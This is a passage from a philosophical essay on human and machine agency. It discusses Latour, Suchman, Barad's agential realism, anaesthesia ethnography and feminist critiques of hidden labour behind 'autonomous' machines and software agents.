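An actor-network theorist can reply that the engineer is a character in a story. In his 1997 article, Latour retains the semiotic principle that a text can define its own context, its readers and even its authors. On that principle, an account produces the designers who appear in it, and this engineer is plainly invented. Latour also complains that readers find scheming humans wherever they look. His study of Louis Pasteur was meant to give microbes their due, but many people read it as the story of a man who wanted power and recruited allies. If readers supply human authors out of habit, then the presence of designers in our stories is evidence of that habit.

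This reply is right that we cannot infer a designer just because a description seems to call for one. People once inferred a designer from the eye, which looks as much as a door-closer does like something with an assigned task, but Darwin showed how the eye could have arisen without one.

Suchman's best answer, though she does not put it in these terms, is that designers of technology leave evidence outside the accounts. Wanda Orlikowski, who studies organisations at MIT, is useful here because she goes further than Suchman in dissolving the distinction between people and things. In *Sociomaterial Practices* (2007), she holds that people and artefacts have no existence apart from their relations. She objects even to saying that they shape each other, since that suggests they were once separate. Her example is a Google search, whose results depend on servers, the PageRank algorithm, the engineers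 who maintain the code, the millions of people whose links the algorithm counts, and the millions who type in queries. The same query will give different results next month, and nobody will have decided their order.

Yet Orlikowski's account also includes Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the doctoral students who created PageRank and obtained a patent on it in 2001. It includes Google's agreement in January 2006 to censor its Chinese service in return for better access to the market. The patent and the agreement would be on record even if she had never written about them. Anyone who doubts that PageRank had designers can check, but nobody could check in the same way whether the eye had one.

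The historical record shows that the designers are in the world, and the analysis of the word "granted" adds very little. Suchman could drop the steps about granting and base her conclusion on what we know about where technologies come from.

Orlikowski's other example shows the limits of that conclusion, because even if people start every technological project, they may not be the source of what the projects turn into. In 2000, a private equity firm that she calls Plymouth gave BlackBerry email devices to 27 of its 33 staff to help them manage their busy lives. By 2004, a senior associate reported that hardly anyone went more than seven or eight minutes without checking for messages. People had come to expect that they could reach each other at any hour. Nobody seems to have initiated this expectation, which grew as each person answered quickly and assumed that the others would too.

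### Is the asymmetry itself a network effect?

A better reply for actor-network theorists is to accept that designers exist and ask what makes them designers. Latour wrote in 1997 that hierarchy, distance and scale are real effects, but that they take "enormous supplementary work" to obtain. An element of a network becomes strategic by having many connections, and it loses its importance when it loses them. The engineer with the seat belt, for example, can initiate a new belt because she has a salary, a test track, suppliers, colleagues who can read her drawings, and a law that requires belts in cars. Without these, she would have only an idea. On this view, the analyst has to explain people's power to initiate projects, and Suchman was wrong to use it as a premise.

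Suchman can accept nearly all of this. She has already said that the difference between humans and machines is historical rather than natural, and a historical difference must be the result of something. The remaining disagreement is about what an analyst may do with such a result.

Suchman could reply that every field uses earlier findings as premises for later inquiries. If people have held the initiative in every technology that historians have studied, an analyst who approaches the next one with no expectation is ignoring evidence. Latour compares his method with cartography, which must be able to record a coastline of any shape and so cannot assume one. This is a fair point about instruments, but a surveyor still takes the old chart along and looks for places where the coast has moved. Treating the asymmetry as an expectation that a particular case might overturn seems better than either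 assuming it or ignoring it, and I see no reason for either side to refuse.

The reply exposes a gap on both sides. Latour says, without apology, that anyone who wants to criticise actor-network theory could criticise its "complete indifference" to providing a model of human competence. But a theory without such a model will struggle to explain why initiative keeps ending up with people, however often they rearrange the network. Suchman doesn't explain this either. She calls the difference historical, which tells us what kind of explanation to look for but doesn't supply one, whereas someone who believes in human nature at least has a candidate.

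She might reply that the regularity is partly a matter of words. We do not call a beaver's dam a technological project, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning that no person planned it. If people count something as a technological project only when a person conceived it, then persons conceive all technological projects. That would explain the regularity without appealing to human nature, but it would also make her premise true by definition, and a definition cannot support a claim about history. To keep the premise informative, she needs to define initiating a project so that a nonhuman could in principle do it.

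### When software assigns tasks to software

Suppose a person asks an AI agent to do a job, and the agent divides it into parts and hands them to other agents. I leave aside whether such systems also choose which projects to start. The agent has assigned tasks to artefacts. If it keeps a log and traces an error to one of the other agents, it has also attributed an action to an artefact. No person did either kind of granting at that point in the chain.

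This is the clearest reason to think that the argument from granting cannot establish anything about persons. The argument shows at most that someone or something does the granting. In the cases Suchman and Latour discussed, humans always did the granting, so they did not need to separate the role from those who filled it.

Suchman's natural reply is to trace the action back to the people who wrote the software and asked for the job. In ordinary cases, such people exist and are easy to identify. But an actor-network theorist can keep going, from the programmer to a manager, to the board that set the manager's budget, and to the competitor the board was worried about. If we trace the action past the software because something else set it going, we need a reason not to trace it past the programmer as well.

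If Suchman based the asymmetry on the claim that people can originate purposes and software cannot, she would be back in the trap she set out to escape. The claim may be true, but it is about a capacity that people have in them and machines lack.

She could instead say that our institutions determine where we stop. The patent on PageRank, for example, went to its creators and not to the computers they used. This answer is entirely historical, so it fits her position much better. But institutions can change. If a legislature recognised a program as an inventor, part of the asymmetry would shift with that decision, and anyone who objected would need a reason beyond past practice.

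Suchman's later writing leans towards this second answer. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she asks that people recognise the agencies and responsibilities involved in the "inevitable cuts" they make between one bounded entity and another. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she says that accountability is not a matter of "identifying authorship in any simple sense". The 1998 essay, by contrast, put great weight on who had conceived and initiated a project. The asymmetry now depends on where people draw the line between persons and machines, and Suchman turns to the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad to explain how people draw such lines.

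## What does it mean to say that agency is reconfigured?

*Posthumanist Performativity* (Barad 2003) explains boundaries by building a general philosophy, *agential realism*, on the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's account of measurement. Suchman uses a sentence from the essay as an epigraph: "Agency is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world". We need Bohr's account to understand what this sentence means.

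### From measurement to the agential cut

In Newton's physics, a particle always has a definite position and momentum (its mass times its velocity), whether or not anyone measures them. In quantum mechanics, a particle cannot have both at once. If a physicist measures a particle's position, then its momentum, then its position again, the two position results will be unrelated.

Bohr looked to the equipment to explain why an experimenter cannot measure position and momentum at the same time. Measuring position requires parts that stay still, such as a ruler nailed to a table, while measuring momentum requires parts that can move, and the two arrangements exclude each other. On Barad's reading, Bohr concluded that the word "position" has a definite meaning only when the fixed equipment is in place, and that the result describes the object and the equipment together. He called this combination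 a *phenomenon*.

Barad's own example is light passing through two slits, which makes the banded pattern that waves make. If the experimenter changes the equipment so that it can register which slit each particle of light goes through, the pattern disappears. Bohr sees no contradiction between these results, although together they seem to show that light is both a wave and a particle. He holds that they belong to two different phenomena, and that neither shows what light is like apart from any equipment.

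Bohr was mostly concerned with what physicists can know and describe. Barad turns his account into a claim about what exists. She holds that the world consists of phenomena, and that separate things emerge within them. "Interaction" suggests that two things existed before they met, so she coins *intra-action* for relations that produce the things they relate. She also widens "apparatus" to cover any practice that draws a boundary, inside or outside a laboratory, with or without people. Such an apparatus has no fixed outer edge; it includes the experimenter's bench and could also include her funding.

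An *agential cut* is the separation that an apparatus makes between what observes and what it observes, or more generally between what acts and what it acts on. Barad thinks the apparatus determines where the separation falls, whereas Descartes always put it between mind and world. The separation is real once the apparatus has made it, since one side can then leave marks on the other, as light does on a screen.

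Her statement about agency follows from this. If things get their boundaries and properties from intra-actions, nothing can have an inherent power to act beforehand. "Agency" then refers to the process by which arrangements change and people and things gain or lose abilities.

### A patient under anaesthesia

The idea is easier to assess in a hospital than in a physics laboratory. Dawn Goodwin (2005), in *Acting in anaesthesia*, studied operating theatres where she had worked as a nurse. She drew on a project whose researchers spent more than 140 hours watching anaesthetic teams in two English hospitals, according to Mort, Goodwin and colleagues (2005), in *Safe asleep?*

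At 08.18 one morning, a man arrived on his bed for a leg operation. The consent form did not record which leg. An operating department practitioner (ODP), who assists the anaesthetist, asked him, and he said the right. The ODP then wrapped a blood pressure cuff round his arm, stuck three leads to his chest and put a sensor on his finger to measure the oxygen in his blood. Dr Butler, the anaesthetist, inserted a thin tube for giving drugs into a vein in the man's hand.

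The man could still talk, and he asked what the figures on the screen were. But he could now also inform the staff without talking. When his heart rate fell to 42, below the preset limit, the machine beeped three times and nobody responded. A little later, Dr Butler injected a drug that raises the heart rate, and neither of them mentioned it.

Dr Butler gave the patient the anaesthetic and told him to keep his eyes open as long as he could. Within seconds he had stopped talking. To keep him supplied with oxygen for the next few minutes, Dr Butler held a mask on his face with one hand and squeezed a bag of gas with the other, while a piece of curved plastic kept his tongue out of the way. The mask did not quite fit and leaked gas until Mark, the operating department practitioner, used a finger to press the man's cheek up to meet it. Dr Butler told Mark the finger was "quite useful".

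A second drug took about three minutes to paralyse the man's muscles. Dr Butler could then pass a breathing tube between the man's vocal cords. The ODP inflated a small balloon to seal it, Dr Butler set the ventilator, and the machine took over the breathing. The ODP, whose finger was free again, went to fetch a fluid warmer. Half an hour after the man arrived, the team had to disconnect him from the equipment in the right order, wheel him next door and reconnect him. A nurse came in just then looking for another anaesthetist, and Dr Butler briefly forgot what he was doing.

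Goodwin followed other patients through the operation itself. In one case the machine beeped and the reading for how much air the patient was breathing out began to flash. His blood pressure still looked normal, but the monitor measured it only every five minutes. Dr Smith told the surgeon that he was hurting the patient, whose local anaesthetic had worn off. Dr Smith injected a painkiller and turned up the anaesthetic gas. The next two blood pressure readings were 160/98 and then 144/87.

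Another patient's blood pressure fell from 91/60 to 80/39 while her anaesthetist discussed a private matter with a colleague in the corner. The monitor displayed the fall throughout, but it could not attach a bag of fluid to raise her blood pressure. By the time the anaesthetist attached one, the reading was 68/30.

Waking reverses the process, though not smoothly. At the end of her operation, a patient, Claire, moved, and the trace of her exhaled carbon dioxide began to rise and fall. Then she lay still and the trace went flat. Dr Woods kept squeezing the bag and told a medical student that she would not take the tube out until Claire was breathing regularly. Claire gagged, chewed the tube and rubbed her eye, and the trace started again. Dr Woods removed the tube, and from then on the staff could tell that Claire was breathing because her oxygen mask steamed up.

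| Stage | What keeps the patient breathing | How the staff learn the patient's condition | Who decides what to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | The patient | Speech, and the first readings on the monitor | The patient, who can still refuse, and the staff |
| First minutes unconscious | The hands of two people, with a bag and mask | Monitor and physical signs | Anaesthetist |
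| On the ventilator | The ventilator, at a rate set by the anaesthetist | Monitor, now including the gases breathed out | Anaesthetist and surgeon |
| Waking | The anaesthetist's hand and the patient, by turns | Monitor, movement and gagging | Anaesthetist |
| Recovery room | The patient | Monitor at first, and increasingly speech | Recovery nurse, with a doctor's prescription, and gradually the patient |

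The capacities in the table change in different ways. Breathing passes from the patient to other people, then to a machine, and back to the patient. The patient's capacity to inform others changes form. Under anaesthesia he can no longer say which leg hurts, but staff can measure how much carbon dioxide he breathes out, which he could not have told them when awake. Decisions pass between people but never to the machine, which runs at a rate Dr Butler chose and sounds its alarm at preset limits. This supports Suchman's claim that humans and machines are asymmetrical, but only for the equipment in these theatres, which was not built to make such decisions.

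Goodwin calls the joined patient and machine a *cyborg*, a term for a hybrid of organism and machine that Donna Haraway reclaimed for feminism, and says that this cyborg speaks. She is answering the historian Mary Poovey, who argued that chloroform silenced Victorian women in labour and left doctors free to interpret their bodies as they pleased. Dr Woods did not have that freedom, because if she had decided that Claire was ready while the trace was flat, Claire would have been unable to breathe and disconnected from the machine that could breathe for her.

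"Speaks" is too strong a word. Goodwin accepts that neither the sleeping patient nor the machine has intentions, and a trace that rules out a doctor's interpretation serves as evidence, as a fossil does when it refutes a theory. But she is right that the patient contributes something the staff cannot invent, and that he can do so only while connected to the machine.

### Is it the patient or the machine?

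In one case from the same fieldwork, practitioners had to make something very like an agential cut. Mort and colleagues describe a kidney patient whose carbon dioxide trace would not fall to its baseline between breaths. The two likely explanations were a leak in the machine, perhaps around a canister of carbon dioxide absorbent that the ODP had found hard to fit that morning, and malignant hyperthermia, a rare inherited reaction to anaesthetic drugs.

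The reading came from both the patient and the machine, and nothing in it showed which was at fault. The ODP and the anaesthetist checked the connections and felt round the canister but found no leak. The anaesthetist reasoned that the patient had been through too many anaesthetics for the disorder to appear now. The patient was also getting cooler, whereas the disorder raises body temperature. The anaesthetist concluded that the reading was wrong and carried on. The trace later returned to normal, and nobody found out why.

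Without Barad's vocabulary, one could reasonably say that the canister either leaked or did not, and that the team was trying to find a boundary that already existed. Barad does not think we can put boundaries wherever we like, and Suchman quotes her remark that materials "kick back" when we engage with them. If the man had had the disorder, blaming the machine would not have cured him. But the staff had to act before the matter was settled, and their decision determined whether they treated the man or dealt with a fault in the machine.

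Suchman describes a milder version of the same shift in her study of a civil engineer who designs roads at a computer-aided design workstation. The engineer has walked the site, read the documents and argued with the people involved, so the lines on her screen connect her to a real place that contains far more than the software can represent. As the computer scientist Susanne Bødker observed, when the work goes well the user works through the software without paying attention to it, but when the software is unfamiliar or goes wrong, it becomes the object of her work. In Barad's terms, the cut has then moved from the far side of the screen to the near side.

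### Individual, spread and configured agency

The oldest account of these cases is that agency belongs to individuals. On this view, Claire always had the ability to breathe and the drugs merely prevented her from using it, just as a sprinter tied to a chair can still run. This fits Claire's breathing, which came back without anyone having to teach her, but it fits Goodwin's own working life less well. As a recovery nurse, she could decide that a patient needed more pain relief, get a prescription and give the drug. As an anaesthetic nurse, with the same knowledge, she could only assist and suggest. Even if this is described as a difference in permission, it changed what she could do, because a nurse without permission cannot give the drug.

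Actor-network theorists would say that agency is spread over a network. This fits the minutes with the mask, when neither man could have managed alone and the bag needed a hand to squeeze it. But once the tube went in, the ODP was no longer indispensable to the patient's breathing and was free to walk about. Even a complete list of the network's members would not show this change, because the members were almost the same just before and just after.

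Suchman uses the word *configuration* for what the list leaves out, which is the specific arrangement that gives its members their capacities. On this third view, agency takes a particular, uneven shape in each arrangement, and reconfiguring it means changing that shape. This claim is more informative than the second because someone who makes it should be able to say which capacities will change if one connection does, and they can be wrong about those details. For example, if the sensor slips off the man's finger, the staff lose a reading, but if the breathing tube comes out while he is paralysed, they have very little time to respond.

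Keyhole surgery shows how such a change can affect people other than the patient. The surgeon watches a picture from a camera instead of looking into the body through a large incision. Suchman summarises a 2003 study by Margunn Aanestad, who found that each change to the equipment required others, which the staff had to work out on the spot. The surgeon could now see only if other people kept the cameras, screens and bodies aligned. These people were mostly nurses, and most of the nurses were women. Their work became more central to the operation, but everyone still thought of them as peripheral.

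### What does this add to actor-network theory?

Callon and Latour could accept nearly everything in the last few paragraphs, since a network can be uneven. Goodwin takes much from Latour, including his claim that action is a property of associations and his warning that people and things cannot swap their properties haphazardly. In her later book, *Acting in Anaesthesia* (2009), she concludes that "agency is relational", which actor-network theorists had been saying since the 1980s.

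Barad's account doesn't give us a difference between people and machines to start from. Barad says that human bodies are not inherently different from nonhuman ones, and refuses to fix the boundary between human and nonhuman before the analysis begins. Latour says much the same, and Barad treats humans and nonhumans at least as symmetrically as he does.

Suchman and Barad require an analyst to look for differences between people and things, which generalised symmetry permits but does not require. Suchman says that feminist research adds constant attention to labour, especially labour that others have ignored, and treats drawing boundaries as political. She follows Barad in demanding that an account explain how humans and nonhumans are related and, at the same time, how they differ. She also asks people to recognise their responsibility for cuts, which researchers share with engineers and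 anaesthetists.

Goodwin is unusually open about where she sets the boundary of her analysis. She admits that one could trace connections from the patient to the people who maintain the machines, and onward without end. She stops at the patient and the machine because both are easy to overlook, neither has intentions that would complicate the analysis, and the patient is the only person in the room physically connected to the equipment. Mort and colleagues, using the same fieldwork, also include the anaesthetist. They begin by describing the patient, the monitoring machines and the anaesthetist symmetrically, then turn to asymmetry because agency and accountability are unequally distributed among them.

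The choice of boundary affects what a reader learns. With Goodwin's, the reader sees a patient who limits what the doctor can conclude, and with the other, an anaesthetist who has to judge between conflicting sources of knowledge. Neither boundary is a mistake, but both leave out the ODP whose finger sealed the mask. Goodwin makes up for this by giving ODPs and nurses their own chapter, which she would have had no reason to write if she had never asked whom her boundary left out.

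It is less clear that this requirement follows from agential realism. Harris and Ashcraft (2019), in *Doing Power, Deferring Difference*, find that scholars of organisation and management have enthusiastically adopted Barad's ideas but put off engaging seriously with difference, so their work reproduces existing inequities. Scholars can therefore use the vocabulary of intra-action without considering who gains and who loses. The requirement comes from the feminist politics that Barad and Suchman bring to their work. An actor-network theorist who shared those politics could meet the same requirement without a new theory of matter.

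### Does quantum mechanics support any of this?

Faye and Jaksland (2021), in *Barad, Bohr, and quantum mechanics*, argue that Barad is not reporting what physicists have discovered, as readers without a background in physics may suppose. They say that Bohr's phenomena concern knowledge and description, that he did not mean them as the basic units of reality, and that there are other interpretations of quantum mechanics. In one of these, Bohmian mechanics, particles have definite positions all along, which is very different from Barad's picture. So agential realism is at best consistent with quantum mechanics, and its place in social theory has to be justified by its usefulness there.

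Barad acknowledges that Bohr did not explore what his insights meant for the nature of reality, and says she has developed views she finds implicit in his writings. But she denies arguing by analogy from atoms to societies. She argues that nothing in Bohr's reasoning justifies confining it to laboratories. This supports her position only if his reasoning was about what exists. If it was about how to describe measurements, extending it to hospitals gives us a rule for describing hospitals, and generalised symmetry is already such a rule.

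The historical question is still open. Halvorson (2025), in *Niels Bohr*, argues that we cannot assess Bohr properly if we separate what exists from the practices through which physicists describe it. If so, calling his view "entirely epistemic" may be too simple. But a more sympathetic reading of Bohr would not show that he was right, let alone that his conclusions hold for nurses.

The better defence is that the claims about hospitals, such as Goodwin's account of the leaking mask, do not depend on Bohr's physics. She reached them by observing operating theatres and drawing on the work of Latour, Haraway and Suchman.

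This defence gives up the support for Barad's boldest thesis, that relations come before the things they relate. The anaesthesia cases do not support it either. The man was talking when he came in, and anaesthetic staff test their machines before the first patient arrives. Even if earlier intra-actions produced both the man and the machine, as Barad could say, each existed before the relation that Goodwin was studying. Bryant's *Phenomenon and Thing* reads Barad more modestly, defining things by capacities that they realise differently in different interactions. This reading is enough for Suchman's claim that agency is configured.

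### If agency belongs to nobody, who is unequal?

Suchman argues that people and machines differ in what they can do, but Barad says that agency is not an attribute that anyone or anything has. Together, these claims seem to leave no separate people and machines for the difference to hold between.

Barad's account still distinguishes persons from machines. An agential cut produces separate parts with definite properties, and these parts can be unequal even though they emerged together. For example, a buyer and a seller exist as such only in a sale, but the seller has the money afterwards. Similarly, Dr Butler could reset the ventilator during the operation, but it could not do the same to Dr Butler.

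But Suchman's asymmetry is supposed to last, and a sale is soon over. When the ventilator goes to the next patient and Dr Butler to the next list, he will still be able to reset the machine he uses there. Barad can partly explain this by saying that the results of earlier intra-actions carry over into later ones, so the anaesthetist arrives with years of training and the machine with its valves and preset limits. This is plausible, but his training still seems to be an attribute of his, however he acquired it. "Agency is not an attribute" therefore overstates the case. It would be more accurate to say that what people and things can do depends both on the arrangement they are in and on what they bring to it from earlier ones.

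For most of the operation, the patient could do less than the ventilator. Charis Thompson's study of infertility clinics, which Suchman discusses, found that women took an active part in having their bodies treated as objects because they wanted a child. The treatment became alienating only when the connection broke down between the woman and the parts of her body being treated. The man with the bad leg had likewise agreed to lose his capacities for a morning so that a surgeon could operate on him.

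The operation was for the patient's benefit, not the ventilator's, and no account of how capacities are redistributed among the people and machines in the room will capture that difference. Barad's theory of reconfiguration is about who and what can act, but Suchman also has to address whose interests count.

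## Whose work disappears when a machine is called autonomous?

Nobody in the operating theatre doubted that the man with the bad leg was a person and the ventilator was not. But people have often had to fight over who counts fully as a person. Feminist scholars of science argue that the line people draw between humans and machines changes with the lines they draw among humans. They think people who say a machine works by itself are usually overlooking particular workers, who tend to have low pay and little standing.

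The cyborg came out of cybernetics and the space race, and by the 1980s it had become an icon of military projects. Donna Haraway reclaimed it for feminism. She thought close connections with machines could also make people's lives better but, as Suchman reports, she urged anyone studying such connections to keep attending to the labour that makes them work. Once that labour drops out of view, the people disappear and the machine becomes mysterious. Goodwin's account of the patient and the anaesthetic machine as a cyborg keeps the labour in view largely because she also wrote a chapter on the nurses and ODPs.

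### The men at the bellows

Haraway's fullest example is Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century natural philosopher who used an air-pump to empty a chamber of air. Such an experiment established a fact only if trustworthy people had seen it and would say so. In a chapter of *Modest_Witness* (1997), reprinted in *The Haraway Reader* (2003), Haraway draws on Elizabeth Potter's work to argue that a trustworthy witness had to be a modest gentleman, meaning that he reported on the world and kept himself out of the report.

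Other people in the building did not count as witnesses. The men who worked the bellows that evacuated the pump were below stage. Women of Boyle's class could watch a demonstration but could not testify to it. At one demonstration, small birds were suffocating in the chamber when the ladies demanded that the air be let back in. Boyle reports that the men later met at night to avoid such difficulties. Margaret Cavendish, a duchess who wrote on natural philosophy, persuaded the Royal Society to let her visit in 1667, but it did not admit women as members until 1945.

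Haraway concludes that the gentleman's "independence" rested on power and on the invisibility of the people who sustained his life and his knowledge. She uses the gentleman as a figure for a habit she thinks has lasted, though she does not claim that Boyle's circle explains all of modern science.

Her example combines two kinds of exclusion. The ladies lost their standing as witnesses, but the pump would have worked just as well without them. The men at the bellows went unnamed, although every result depended on their labour. Only the second kind of exclusion shows how a device, or a scientist, can look self-sufficient because somebody else's effort is out of sight.

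### What Latour leaves out

Haraway thinks Latour exposed the modest gentleman brilliantly and then put another hero in his place. In *Science in Action* (1987), Latour describes scientists collecting allies and winning trials of strength until their opponents give up. Haraway objects that this makes science a war, and that Latour's own method is also warlike, since his reader is supposed to come away with the strongest story. Someone who never enters the contest, such as a man pumping bellows, is hard to notice in this kind of story.

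She also finds Latour and his colleagues inconsistent. They pride themselves on showing that everything in a laboratory gets its properties in the course of the work. Yet they treat gender and race as properties people already have when they arrive, so the only question left is whether any women were in the room. Haraway suspects they have mistaken feminist work for the old habit of explaining science by ready-made social forces. The feminists she has in mind argue that Boyle's experiments helped *make* gender. Men's modesty became a virtue of the mind and gave them authority, while women's remained a virtue of the body and kept them out of sight.

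This second criticism is the stronger one, because it requires only that Latour apply his own rule consistently. The complaint about war applies mostly to one book, and the essay on the door-closer contains no war. Latour does notice the porter in that essay, but he treats the man as an unreliable component and does not ask what happens to him after the centre buys a spring.

The sociologist Judy Wajcman gives actor-network theory more credit. In *TechnoFeminism*, Wajcman (2004) accepts that objects help to hold societies together and that most social theorists had ignored them. She objects to the theorists' method of tracing networks through observable interactions, because people whom a network shuts out leave few interactions to trace. Many women assemble, sell, clean and use technologies, but few design them, so a study that stays close to the designers will include hardly any women.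 She says the theorists are more interested in delegation to actants than in "the inequalities that arise in delegations among ...".

Wajcman's example is Latour's book on Aramis, a failed plan for a Paris transit system of small separate cabins. Latour gives speaking parts to engineers, politicians and even Aramis itself, but not to the women who might have travelled in it. Wajcman points out that women make shorter and more complicated journeys than men, often with shopping and small children, and that a small closed cabin exposes them to harassment. She suggests that this may help explain resistance to the project, but that is a guess. Aramis failed before it could change anyone's journey, so women travellers had little chance to resist it. The omission is still real, because designers decide what a cabin will be like long before any passenger gets in.

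### Who sorted humans from nonhumans?

Monica Casper worried that talk of nonhuman agency takes the division between humans and nonhumans for granted. She proposed that scholars study how people sort things into these categories in practice, an approach Suchman adopts.

*Reframing and grounding nonhuman agency* (Casper, 1994) has the subtitle "what makes a fetus an agent?" Casper's research was on experimental surgery before birth. In *The Making of the Unborn Patient*, she recounts that a doctor named Liley pioneered blood transfusions in the womb in 1963. Doctors could then treat an impaired fetus directly, and it began to count as a patient.

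Generalised symmetry is a poor guide to describing fetal surgery. Analysts take a side in a bitter dispute whether they list the fetus among the nonhuman actants or among the humans. Describing everything in the same terms doesn't help either, because a surgeon can reach the fetus only through a pregnant woman. The more an account presents the fetus as an actor in its own right, the easier it becomes to treat the woman as its surroundings.

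Few classifications are as contested as this one. Nobody's standing depends on whether a door-closer is human, so Casper's question matters little in that case. It matters more when calling something an agent changes how people treat someone else involved.

Casper and Adele Clarke's study of the Pap smear connects this to paid work. The smear became the world's main screening test for cancer although it is an awkward tool. Saying that it detects cancer leaves out the technician who examines it. According to Wajcman, Casper and Clarke found that the test's success depended partly on turning the technician's job into women's work, with low pay for a difficult task.

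### A pleasure to serve

Some years before 1995, a cash machine returned Alexandra Chasin's card and displayed the message "Thank you, Alexandra Chasin, it was a pleasure serving you." She wanted to ask what it knew about pleasure. She discusses the message in her chapter of *Posthuman Bodies* (1995), edited by Halberstam and Livingston.

The designers wanted the machine to seem human, and since nobody can imitate a human being in general, they had to give it a particular language and manner. They chose standard American English and the manner of a contented servant, which employers have long expected of women and of workers. The message also hid the work that bank staff, programmers and the people who made the chips, often in poor countries, had put into the service. Some of them presumably took no pleasure in that work.

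Chasin thinks that servants have always blurred the line between people and tools. She quotes a writer who lists the things humans have invented to make life easier: the wheel, fire, tools, "servants, of course", and then computers. Servants have mostly been women from groups with few other choices. African Americans made up 24 per cent of female servants and laundresses in the United States in 1890 and 40 per cent in 1920. In the early 1960s, one domestic worker said she could have put up with even the pay and the conditions if her employers had treated her like a human being. In 1983, a woman in southern California published *Tell-a-Maid*, a pad of tear-out printed instructions in Spanish and English for employers to hand to their staff. Gloria Molina, a Los Angeles politician, said that it removed human contact and created "little robots". At about the same time, banks were giving their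 machines human names, such as Tillie the Teller.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to names like Tillie because they deceive people about what a machine is. Chasin disagrees about what is wrong with these names. She thinks they leave in place the assumption that a decent life requires a class of servants, human or not.

Chasin argues that machines built to take over drudgery have not ended the use of servants, although that hope seems a good reason to build them. In a passage that Suchman quotes, she says that the number of electronic appliances in American homes rose together with the number of domestic workers during the Reagan and Bush years. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan had found that earlier appliances did not save housewives much time.

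This refutes the claim that machines inevitably replace servants, but it doesn't show that the appliances kept domestic service going. Chasin herself mentions that the gap between rich and poor was widening in those years. That could explain both trends, since the rich could afford more gadgets and more staff, and the poor needed the jobs.

### Jeeves as software

*Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT*, by Suchman, compares the "software agents" of the late 1990s to Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels, who brings his employer tea at exactly the right temperature and rescues him from every difficulty. A research article from 2000 defined such agents as programs that "act autonomously on behalf of the user" and gave sorting email, filtering information and scheduling meetings as examples. Suchman remarks that "autonomy" is a large word for such ordinary tasks.

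A more ambitious example comes from a 2001 article in *Scientific American* by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and his co-authors, in which a woman named Lucy uses a software agent to arrange her mother's physical therapy. The agent gets the details of the treatment from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated therapists within twenty miles who are covered by her mother's insurance, and tries to match their free appointments with Lucy's and her brother's timetables. Lucy and her brother send its first plan back for changes.

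Suchman finds that all these descriptions require a good agent to be "autonomous, on the one hand, and just what we want, on the other". Writers on management had long recognised this difficulty with human delegates, who become less reliable as they become more able to pursue their own interests. Jeeves is supposed to be the exception, but in Wodehouse's stories he manages his employer at least as much as he serves him.

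The two demands do not strictly contradict each other, since Lucy can fix the goal and leave the means to her agent. But to choose the means well, the agent needs a sense of what she would object to, including things she never thought to mention. The more steps it takes alone, the more such choices it makes, so the tension grows with the length of the task and is slight for a program that only sorts email.

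Suchman then asks who has been left out, and borrows an answer from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. A 1953 photograph shows one of the Macy Conferences, where the founders of cybernetics worked out their ideas. The conference assistant, Janet Freed, has her back to the camera and is reaching towards a machine. Hayles imagines a man who dictates a letter to Miss Freed and leaves to catch a plane. When he gets back, the letter is on his desk, ready to sign. As far as he can tell, he spoke and the letter appeared, but Miss Freed knows that someone had to put the words on paper.

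Suchman worries that software agents encourage more and more people to see the world as that man does. She adds that smooth service on the screen depends on "growing numbers of human workers", though she gives no figures. The scenario with Lucy supports her point in a small way. Somebody at each clinic has to keep the list of free appointments up to date, somebody has to rate the therapists, and a therapist has to treat Lucy's mother.

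### Does a machine with helpers lack autonomy?

An engineer could accept all of this and reply that the human work is in the past. People built the machine and taught it, just as parents and teachers bring up a child, and nobody denies that an adult makes her own decisions just because she once had teachers.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the hidden people do and when they do it. The Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton shown across Europe, had a strong player hidden in its cabinet. Revealing him showed that the machine did not play chess. A modern chess program also depends on many people, including programmers and chip makers, but none of them chooses its moves once the game has started. Revealing their work changes who deserves credit for the program but does not affect how it plays.

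The Pap smear is like the Turk in this respect, because a technician has to judge the slides. The men at the bellows are a less clear case. The experiment would have stopped without them, but Boyle directed the work and decided what to test.

"Autonomous" can therefore mean either needing nobody or choosing one's next steps without direction from anyone else. No machine is autonomous in the first sense, and neither was Boyle. Hidden labour counts against autonomy in the second sense only where the hidden worker makes the choices.

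The AI agents of 2026 involve both kinds of labour. Their language models learned from text that people wrote, and developers pay people to write example answers and to rate the ones a system produces. This work shapes what an agent tends to do, but most of it is over before a user assigns a task. If the agent then searches, writes and runs programs for an hour with nobody watching, the choices it makes in that hour are not the raters' choices, even though their work influenced them. But if a remote worker quietly takes over whenever the system gets stuck, the maker's claim of autonomy is false for those steps, and a buyer would be right to feel cheated. Determining which description fits a given product requires records of who intervened and when.

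Suchman's joke about the large word and the small task is therefore partly out of date. The word "autonomous" fits an agent that works through many steps alone much better than it fit a program that sorted email. The double demand she noticed has become more pressing for the same reason. Users cannot tell whether an agent will do what they want from knowing who rated the training answers.

The labour argument is stronger as a claim about fairness among people. When a company says that its system did the work, that affects who gets paid and thanked, and can make it harder to say who is to blame. None of this depends on how capable the system is, and the workers would deserve their wages even if it were autonomous in every sense.

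It also points to a difference between people and machines that does not suit Suchman very well. The notice at La Halle aux Cuirs said that the door-closer was on strike, which was funny because door-closers do not strike. A porter, a technician or a woman paid to rate answers can strike, because they need a wage and can refuse to work without one. Workers have this need as living people, and a purely historical account of the difference between humans and machines has no obvious place for it.

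## Who answers for what a machine does?

A porter who leaves the door open on a freezing day can expect someone to ask him why, and he may lose his job. When a door spring fails, people ask whoever fitted it or was supposed to maintain it. Suchman increasingly based her asymmetry between people and machines on this difference in accountability. Her argument uses two senses of the word.

### Being understood and having to answer

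Ethnomethodologists call an action accountable when other people can see what it is and could describe it. A driver who slows down and signals makes her turn accountable to everyone behind her. The copier study is about this kind of accountability.

In the more familiar sense, someone is accountable if others can demand an explanation from her, and can blame her, penalise her or make her put things right. This is different from being intelligible to others. A getaway driver who signals at every junction is intelligible to the traffic behind her, but she will still have to answer for her part in the crime. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that he cannot explain.

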